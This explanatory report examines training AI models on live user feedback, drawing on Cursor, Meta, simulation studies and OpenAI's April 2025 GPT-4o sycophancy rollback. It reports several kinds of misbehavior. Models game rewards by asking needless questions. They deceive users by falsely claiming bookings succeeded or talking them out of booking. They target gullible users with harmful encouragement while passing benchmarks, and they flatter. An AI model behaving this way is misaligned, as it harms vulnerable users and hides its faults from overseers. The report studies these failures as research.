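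Because of the other flaw, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of answers with edits began to fall sharply, and Cursor noticed and changed the reward to stabilize the behavior. In Meta's experiment, by contrast, training on hearts made the chatbot ask fewer questions. Both changes came from how the reward treated questions, whether or not the user needed one.

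### Where a live loop fits into training

Companies can't build a good model from user reactions alone. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model, so it gets no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied some of the infrastructure, adds that a simulated task can be repeated 16 or 128 times to see which attempts work best. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt, and a bad one wastes that person's time.

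Cursor may also not keep up its five-hour cycle continuously. Cassano describes shipping updated versions every few hours. But in late April 2026, when a user complained in the forum thread *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026) that the model had become much worse within three days, someone replied that it was a myth that Composer 2 was retrained every five hours. The reply said that the version in use was static and that faults in that session had caused the trouble. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* emphasizes artificial coding tasks, and the new model had 25 times as many of them as Composer 2.

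Users of a bug-finding model from Cognition, another coding company, complained that it reported bugs that a quick look at a variable's definition would have ruled out. From these complaints, Cognition realized that the model had no efficient way to look up definitions, which a thumbs-down would not have revealed. It added tools for this and retrained the model with them.

RedNote, a Chinese social network, retrained the model behind its AI search and tested it on randomly chosen users. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports that engagement rose and users rephrased their searches less often. The researchers interpret the drop in rephrasing as a sign that one answer was enough. That is the most likely explanation, but a confident wrong answer would also stop people from searching again.

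### Whether users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation. But they argue that a hack is also less likely to succeed in live training, because people trying to get something done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. They write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

According to Jain in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, live tests at Cursor catch cases where code looks correct to an automated grader but feels worse to the developer. A preview of Cognition's SWE-1.6 had a similar fault. It scored 11% higher than its predecessor on a coding benchmark, but Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it tended to overthink and check its own work too much. Impatient users would notice this fault even though a benchmark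 that counts only correct solutions would miss it.

Cursor's own examples are weaker support for the argument. The company noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask them would never have reversed by itself. Jackson and colleagues also add the condition that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition makes the argument close to true by definition, and the difficulty is in meeting it.

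The argument is most convincing for code that must run. When a program crashes, the person who asked for it usually sees the crash and has every reason to complain or undo the edit. But code that runs and has a security hole, or will be hard to maintain, can stay in a project for months and count as a success. A programmer may also keep a mediocre edit because fixing it isn't worth the effort. Even programmers' satisfaction can be misleading. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, one developer describes AI as a "dopamine shortcut button" and says that pressing it is more enjoyable than grueling debugging, even if it has only a tiny chance of solving the problem.

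Conversation gives users far less evidence of whether an answer is good. The man with the sore knee who takes ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets gets no error message to paste into the chat. He may feel better within hours, while any strain on his kidneys might appear only in a blood test weeks later. In Meta's experiment, users gave more hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye, and the researchers recognized the farewells as reward hacking when they read the answers.

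Meta's reward model predicted that users would like version 12 of its characters, but their behavior in live conversations proved the prediction wrong. Like fresh ratings, this check fails when users react well to something that is bad for them. OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update had favorable A/B results, but OpenAI later had to withdraw it.

### What a short test of averages can miss

An A/B test measures nothing that happens after it ends. After a week, a cheerful new tone may still be a novelty, and programmers are unlikely to notice their skills fading. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor can check later whether the code is still there, but if it releases a new version every five hours, most later consequences will appear after several newer versions have replaced the one responsible.

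A company could keep a randomly chosen group on an old model for several months and compare them with users who receive every update. This would measure the effect of the whole loop, including slow changes in what people want, instead of just a single version. Neither Meta nor Cursor reports such a comparison. Meta shows engagement with its characters growing over nine months, but says that model updates account for only part of the growth. The comparison would also leave some users without improvements for months, and a company might reasonably refuse to withhold a safety fix for that long.

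Averages can conceal serious harm to a few people, and simulations suggest that a model can learn to behave badly only toward the small minority who reward it for doing so. Suppose a new version increases activity by 1% for nearly everyone but leads one user in 10,000 to have a crisis and stop using the product. Average activity still rises by about 0.99%. Counting crises directly might not reveal the harm either. If the old version led to one crisis per 100,000 users and the new one led to two, the expected counts in a test with 100,000 people in each group would be one and two, a difference that chance could easily produce even with random assignment.

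Companies can reduce the risk by examining vulnerable groups separately and by having people read conversations, as Meta's researchers did when they found the farewells. They can also use more than one measure, as Jain writes that Cursor does when it looks for consistent movement across several measures of how well the agent did. This makes it harder for a model to exploit a quirk in one measure, but offers little protection if all the measures depend on what the user noticed.

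### Who is heard in user data

Only 0.1% of messages to Meta AI get a heart, so the people who send hearts have a great deal of influence over a model that everyone uses. Someone who asks for a recipe, gets a good one and starts cooking gives no sign of satisfaction in this data. The A/B test has the same problem when it measures hearts. It shows that the aggressive version pleased people who send hearts, but not what everyone else thought of the bubblier tone. Measures such as breadth or whether an edit survives are better here because they don't require anyone to click on a rating.

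Frequent users also have more influence on the training data. Cursor reports that its most engaged 10% of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. If the company sampled its training data in proportion to tokens, these users would each have, on average, about 17 times the influence of other users. Developers can partly correct for such imbalances. Meta limited any one character to 3% of the conversations it selected for training so that the most popular characters wouldn't dominate, although this doesn't limit how much one person contributes.

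The same reaction can mean different things from different people. Cursor described a study of tens of thousands of users in which junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. People also differ in how good generated code must be before they use it. If a beginner accepts nearly every suggestion and an expert rejects any that is imperfect, the suggestions shown to the beginner would count as better in training, even if the quality was the same.

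People who dislike a model enough to leave stop supplying training data, so later rounds mostly use data from those who stayed. A well-designed A/B test can still count the people who left. Meta's measure of breadth does this, because a user who stops chatting counts as inactive for the rest of the week, but its measure of depth leaves out anyone who was never active during the test.

Some users choose to keep their conversations private. ChangeRadar's *Cursor*, a page that tracks the product's prices and features, lists a team-wide privacy mode in Cursor's plan for teams. Where such a setting excludes conversations from training, its users still receive the retrained model, but their conversations don't affect how it changes. If banks and hospitals choose privacy more often than hobbyists do, the training data will underrepresent the work in which mistakes are most serious.

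## Controlled experiments with simulated feedback

In a simulation, a program with known preferences stands in for the rater or the user, so researchers can see when training departs from those preferences. A/B tests, by contrast, can't show whether users are right to like a new model. Simulations also let researchers rerun the same loop with one setting changed, or study harms that would be unethical to cause in real people.

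### Whether more rounds reduce overoptimization

To measure overoptimization, researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and train a much smaller reward model on the preference labels it produces. They then train the assistant on the small model's scores while tracking the gold model's scores. A widening gap between the two sets of scores is a sign of overoptimization.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this loop. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the assistant 410 million, and the small reward models 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest assistant wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and, with it, the assistant. They varied three things:

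- **Comparisons.** The new reward model learned from the latest round's comparisons, from all rounds pooled, or from a sample of all rounds no larger than one round's data.
- **Reward.** The assistant trained on the newest reward model, on the average or lowest score from all the reward models so far, or on a single model made by averaging their parameters.
- **Starting point.** The assistant restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model, continued from the previous round's result, or started somewhere between the previous round's start and its result.

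The gap between the two scores shrank over the rounds but never closed, and most methods gained little after the third round. Pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the supervised model did best.

In the first round, gold scores fell below zero once the assistant's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. With repeated rounds and restarts, they stayed positive even beyond that point. A divergence of 200 is extreme, since the corresponding figure in Anthropic's 2022 experiments was a little over 25. With β at 0.0001, the penalty for a divergence that large was only 0.02 points of reward. A developer would probably stop earlier, but pooling also scored clearly higher at divergences between 50 and 200.

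One setup isolates the effect of fresh feedback better than Anthropic's weekly loop could. The reward model used only the latest comparisons and the assistant restarted each round, so the fourth round had the same amount of data and starting assistant as the first. It still did much better, so the gain must have come from comparing answers by a trained assistant. Pooling comparisons from all rounds did better still, but Wolf and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data by the fourth round. When the total number of comparisons was fixed, mixing in old ones was only slightly better than discarding them.

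Continuing from the previous assistant gave the worst results. The model overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had made its answers less varied, which left little to learn from. Starting partway back led to steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. A company that builds version 8 of an assistant directly on version 7 may therefore keep version 7's faults, while one that restarts loses some of the earlier progress.

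The larger of the two small reward models improved results, especially for methods that combined several reward models. Commercial reward models are far larger, so those methods may rank differently at that size.

### How often to collect feedback

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared four ways of collecting choices. The assistant was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback served as the rater.

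- **One-off:** collect every choice on the starting model's answers, then train.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 choices, retrain from the original starting point on all the choices so far, and collect the next choices on the new assistant's answers.
- **Continuous:** update the reward model and the assistant after every 64 choices.
- **Guided:** update continuously, and ask the rater about the pair of answers whose outcome the reward model is least sure of.

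All three repeated schedules did much better than one-off collection. The guided method matched one-off collection of 200,000 choices with fewer than 20,000. At $5 per human comparison, that would cut the cost from $1 million to under $100,000. The researchers also project that a million guided choices would match a billion one-off choices, but they extrapolated this from runs of at most 200,000 choices.

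To find an informative pair, the guided method samples 16 answers to a prompt and has 100 small networks predict the rater's choice for each possible pair. It picks the pair with the largest variance in those predictions. If half the networks give one answer a 90% chance of winning and half give it 10%, the variance is 0.16, and asking the rater will show which half is right. If all 100 give each answer a 50% chance, the variance is zero, and the networks would learn little from the rater's choice. For example, when a prompt asks whether a text is positive or negative, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." reveals almost nothing, but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative. The method could help with a problem Meta had when training Llama 2, where raters found more and more pairs nearly equal.

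Continuous training used to collapse after a while. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the signal that strengthens or weakens each answer:

p − ½ + ε

Here p is the predicted chance that the answer beats the competing answer, and ε is a small positive number. Training also pulls the assistant toward a running average of its recent versions.

Over 200,000 choices, the continuous schedule builds on the previous assistant about 3,000 times. Building on the previous assistant was the worst option in Wolf and colleagues' study. The results probably differ because the assistant in that study moved further between corrections, taking 6,000 training steps against a fixed reward model. In the continuous schedule, new choices correct the reward model after every small batch.

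Savings would probably be smaller with real raters, who are less consistent. The simulated rater's preferences never change, its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and it was also used to score the final results.

### Users who reward harmful answers

Both of these experiments used the simulated rater's approval as the ground truth. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead simulated users whose approval conflicted with their own interests.

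The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and about 130,000 conversation openings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each round, the assistant talked to simulated users, and a language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely, and the next round used the updated assistant. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), resembles DPO but doesn't need two answers to the same question, so it suits the single ratings that products collect.

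| Setting | Situation | Why a bad answer earns a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user feels tempted by drugs, theft or violence | The user wants encouragement | To encourage the behavior, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | A user wants a flight, table or ticket, but the booking tool always fails | The user can't see the failure | To claim success, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
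| Advice on actions | A user is unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking | Simulated users who go ahead enjoy it and rate later replies higher | To leave out the risks and nudge the user to go ahead |
| Politics | A user asks about a charged topic | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one example, a chef who has survived an overdose asks about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model calls a small hit a great idea. In another, a transplant patient considers skipping the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the model replies, "trust your gut". Some of this behavior carried over to other settings. The model trained on advice about actions also lied about bookings.

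The starting model had behaved almost entirely well, apart from some of its advice on actions, and it was not trained to look for harmful replies. Its replies varied by chance, and the more indulgent ones tended to rank in the top sixteenth. Each round then started from a slightly more indulgent model.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Most people presumably wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending heroin, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of gullible users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and independent users, who did not. The assistant received notes describing these traits in each user, as it might from a chatbot's memory feature.

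Even when only 2% of the users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behavior while treating everyone else appropriately. The researchers sent the trained model nearly identical messages from a gullible and an independent version of a chef who shouts at his staff and his wife. It praised the independent chef for recognizing the harm he was causing but told the gullible one that his wife needed to be more submissive.

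In a post about the study, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers report that gullible users received almost the same amount of harmful advice whatever their share of the population. They suggest that the number of such users matters more than their share, and point out that a model can learn about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training data is about the city.

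However, the model also has to recognize these users. Suppose harmful encouragement gains one point from a gullible user and loses one point from anyone else. It then raises the model's expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gullible. When half of all users are gullible, even a weak hint that a user is gullible is enough. When 2% are, other users outnumber them 49 to 1, so the hint must be more than 49 times as common among gullible users as among others. The notes in the 2% test could be that informative because they described the trait outright.

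In the ICLR version of their paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested less obvious hints, but with half the users gullible. The model learned quickly when the only difference in the notes was whether the user liked red or blue. When the opening messages were identical and the model had to judge from the user's next message, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others, who would never have rewarded such replies. These tests don't show whether a model can target a group that is both small and hard to recognize.

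Paid raters are harder to target because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information it could use to target them.

### Why safety data and a filter fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried to reduce the harmful behavior by mixing public safety data into every round, including comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 project. This barely helped, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. General examples of safe answers may teach a model little about how to respond to one particular kind of user.

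The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. In different versions, it followed a general instruction, followed a list of principles, or scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. In another version, the researchers used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version solved the problem or was clearly the best.

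The filter caught most of the harmful conversations in therapy talk and politics, but the model still learned to produce them. Another failure was that the filter eventually rejected almost every conversation in therapy talk.

Suppose the filter removes replies with harm scores above 2, and the first replies score between 1 and 2, so all of them pass. Users prefer those near 2, so training favors them. The next version's replies might score between 1.5 and 2.5. The filter removes those above 2, but users again prefer the most indulgent of the rest. Each round therefore pushes the model toward more harmful replies, even though it never trains on one that the filter would remove.

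In the booking tasks, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, and the filter didn't catch this. For example, when someone wanted a pass for a film festival, the model dwelt on how tiring subtitles can be. The filter's input showed that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions specifically described hiding errors as deception.

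Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity would not have alerted a developer. The first test in the table measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how the model's feedback on a piece of writing changes when the user says they like it or wrote it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 attempts to finish a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse.

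| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gullible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gullible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

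The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the untrained model on tests made up of quiz questions and poems. The tests don't include gullible people asking whether to steal, so they don't trigger the behavior the model learned. Adding safety data made the problem worse in one way, because the model looked safer than before training but still encouraged harm.

Reading a random sample of conversations could miss the problem too. If 1% of conversations resemble therapy and 2% of those involve a gullible user, one conversation in 5,000 is affected. Someone who reads 1,000 at random has an 82% chance of seeing none. Developers would do better to ask the model the same question with different notes about the user and compare the answers.

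The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning sign either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think in a private scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the model wrote that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die from taking methamphetamine, then concluded that the doctors were wrong.

### Rating the outcome instead of the answer

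In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator sees a simulated outcome before rating the conversation. This is meant to prevent ratings that people would regret once they knew the outcome, such as a thumbs-up for a booking assistant from a diner who later arrives to find no table.

The main test used a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products. The simulated customer had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and had to ask the assistant about it. The researchers gave each outcome a "true utility". Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product earned the maximum score of 1.

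When Llama models trained on ratings given at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose but true utility fell. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K screens when none did. The result supports Williams and colleagues' basic finding in a more ordinary task, with customers who weren't especially gullible. Satisfaction and utility both rose when the ratings came after a simulated purchase and its outcome.

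Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated the conversation before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
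| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants had almost the same satisfaction scores at first, so a company that ran an A/B test on immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to choose the better one. A standard sycophancy test was also little use as a warning, because the score of a model trained on immediate ratings rose only from 68.5% to 70.0%.

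The simulated outcome can help without being perfect, because it depends on what the customer bought rather than on what the assistant said about it, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the simulation must include the relevant harm. Checking whether a television has an 8K screen is easy, but someone who tries smoking may still be glad a week later, and the man with the sore knee would need a simulation that modeled the effects on his kidneys over several weeks. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with complex causes over a long period will need more elaborate methods.

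### How far to trust simulated users

Language models tend to simulate users poorly. Developers train them to be helpful and clear, while real users can be vague, impatient or uncooperative. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of tasks with real users but 82.4–84.4% when leading commercial models played the users. With simulators built for the purpose, the completion rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users.

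Simulated users are also too agreeable. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they are more sycophantic than the models they talk to, while real users are less so. The difference appears in the user's first response and grows over the conversation. A language model playing a gullible person may therefore reward flattery more readily than a real gullible person would, and training on its ratings could exaggerate how quickly harm appears.

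Williams and colleagues also chose conditions in which bad behavior would be rewarded. They acknowledge that real booking tools don't always fail and that harmful choices don't reliably lead to a good experience. They aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Harmful behavior also increased in Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to one small model. But all of these models date from 2024. Newer models have had different safety training and are probably better at picking up hints about a user, so the old rates of harm are a poor guide to how newer models would behave.

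Their main reply to doubts about realism is that a few users who reward harmful answers are enough, even if most users don't resemble the simulated ones. The praise for inappropriate answers in WildChat showed that such users exist. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that even a single user could change a model's behavior for everyone through prompts and votes alone, although this was a deliberate attack.

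Real feedback is much sparser than in the simulation, where one conversation in eight received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. At Meta AI, users gave hearts to 0.1% of replies. At that rate, if gullible users sent 2% of a million messages, the training data would contain 20 of their hearts. With a billion messages, it would contain 20,000. A very popular product could therefore collect enough feedback from a small group for a model to learn to exploit that group, provided the group is easy enough to recognize.

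## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days after finishing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the updated model flattered users too much. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this and related problems.

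### How OpenAI updated ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the model at the time. Teams tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one version. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. These covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Each signal had a weight, as in Meta's experiment with hearts, but OpenAI hasn't published the weights.

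A new version then went through four kinds of checks:

- Offline tests measured its performance on fixed sets of questions, including mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- In-house specialists in model behavior talked with it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
- Safety tests could block a release. They mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered sensitive topics such as suicide and health.
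- A small A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much people used each version.

According to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), engineers built many versions of GPT-4o for the April update and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. One version, called HH internally, did best in the A/B tests. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

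### From release to rollback

OpenAI started releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Complaints began right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other answers were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

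By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior wasn't acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, called GG, dated from late March and also had problems. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, described the restored model as having "more balanced behavior". But chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

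### How a modest reward can change the winner

OpenAI suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together made the model more sycophantic. The changes included better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One of them was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

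An invented example shows how this could happen. Someone asks whether to spend their savings on a cereal cafe. A frank answer points out that the rent would probably exceed the takings, and a flattering answer praises the idea. The main signal has a weight of 1 and prefers the frank answer. A new thumbs signal has a weight of 0.25, and a signal for personal touches has a weight of 0.2. (OpenAI hasn't said whether its memory changes affected the reward, so the personal signal is purely for illustration.)

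| Reward | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 | Frank |
| Thumbs signal, before weighting | 0.30 | 0.90 | Flattering |
| Personal signal, before weighting | 0.40 | 0.80 | Flattering |
| Main + 0.25 × thumbs | 0.875 | 0.825 | Frank |
| Main + 0.2 × personal | 0.880 | 0.760 | Frank |
| Main + 0.25 × thumbs + 0.2 × personal | 0.955 | 0.985 | Flattering |

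Each added signal passes when tested separately, because the frank answer still scores higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.03 higher, even though the main signal still has more than twice the weight of the other two combined. Training can magnify this small lead. In the formula for the best policy, it multiplies the odds in favor of the flattering answer by e^(0.03/β), or about 20 if β is 0.01.

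### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI's safety tests were also poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because the person most at risk from flattery is usually a well-meaning user, not a malicious one.

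The A/B test was favorable partly because OpenAI judged the model by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the basis of the new reward in training. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training rewards it and the test counts it as an improvement. Choosing the most popular of several versions adds to the problem, since the winner may be the one that flatters most effectively.

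OpenAI writes that some in-house testers found the model's behavior slightly "off" but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the newspaper's account suggests that the concern was more specific than a vague feeling.

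OpenAI released HH anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision is easier to understand given that the testers had only an impression, while the product team had numbers from real users. These included the rate of return visits, which had become an important measure at the company. A test for sycophancy would have let the testers quantify their impression.

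### How much the case can prove

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and published no experiment to separate the causes. It could have retrained the model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and compared the results, much as Meta varied only the weight on hearts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams examined HH and reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. But their account doesn't describe such a comparison either.

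The new reward may have made an existing tendency much worse, rather than being the whole cause of the sycophancy. GG was already sycophantic before the April update, which OpenAI says introduced the additional thumbs signal. In March, Altman had also received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The model's behavior improved quickly after OpenAI changed the prompt, which is consistent with this, but a new instruction can also suppress a fault that came from training.

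It isn't clear how new the use of thumbs data was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account of the same name, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the data this way before. However, OpenAI had said in its first account that it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models. The April update may therefore have used this feedback in a new way or given it more weight.

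The case shows that a leading company can withdraw a version within a week even though it passed the company's offline tests and won its A/B test. OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission.

The case is a less clear example of users approving of something that harms them, because users were also the ones who complained. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and flattery may well become tiresome over time. But the complaints started within hours or days, so fatigue can't explain all of them. The people who complained publicly may also not have been typical. A small minority posting absurd answers can embarrass a company even if most users are pleased. OpenAI has not published how many users disliked HH.

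Public complaints also seem to reveal only blatant flattery. GG went back into service, and GPT-4o remained the default until August. Over the spring and summer, some people talked with ChatGPT for many hours a day while it validated their delusions. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so withdrawing it can't have removed most of the risk. However, case reports don't show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot.

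### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction" and to offer a choice of personalities. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

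Tests for sycophancy followed. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5 and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's fast model and 4 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that sycophancy in early A/B tests was 69% less common for free users of the fast model and 75% less common for paying users. The fast model's offline score is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, so the two methods roughly agree. They could still miss the same sycophantic behavior if both use the same definition of sycophancy.

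The A/B results also show that OpenAI had started to use live tests to look for bad behavior as well as popularity. It did this again with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, after working with clinicians on mental health, and published early measurements of how often the model gave undesired answers in sensitive conversations during A/B testing. Even a rough count of these rare answers is a better way to judge safety than thumbs-up clicks.

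OpenAI has kept at least part of its promise to announce small updates. In its release notes for January 22, 2026, it described a change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, the kind of update it had previously thought too subtle to announce. Users can also choose from several personalities, such as "candid" and "friendly".

The promise about long-term satisfaction is the hardest to assess because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how it measures such satisfaction or how much weight it has in training. The company still trains on users' behavior. GPT-5 launched with a router, which selects the model that answers each request, and OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as which answers users prefer, when they switch models, and measured correctness.

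Return visits cover a longer period than a click, but they are still a poor proxy for long-term benefit, since HH did well on them too. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company pays attention to whether users return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people who have become dependent on it also return. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition in a message that linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Employees told the newspaper that Turley also wrote that the safer model wasn't connecting with users.

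### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users objected. Some found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had asked for more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to developers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because of the newer model's colder personality. OpenAI's stated reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure probably understates the demand. If it is a share of all users, it includes the many who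 didn't pay and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, 0.1% would still be 800,000 people.

The users who wanted to keep GPT-4o knew it well and had heard the criticism, so their preference was more considered than a hasty click. Some may have depended on the model in a way that was bad for them, while others may simply have found it better for writing stories. A company that followed its safety tests would have retired the model sooner, despite these users' wish to keep it.

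### Pleasing users under the new Model Spec

At the time of the April update, the Model Spec already said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". For subjective questions, it described the assistant as a firm sounding board rather than a sponge that doles out praise. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but lacked a way to check whether training had produced a model that followed it.

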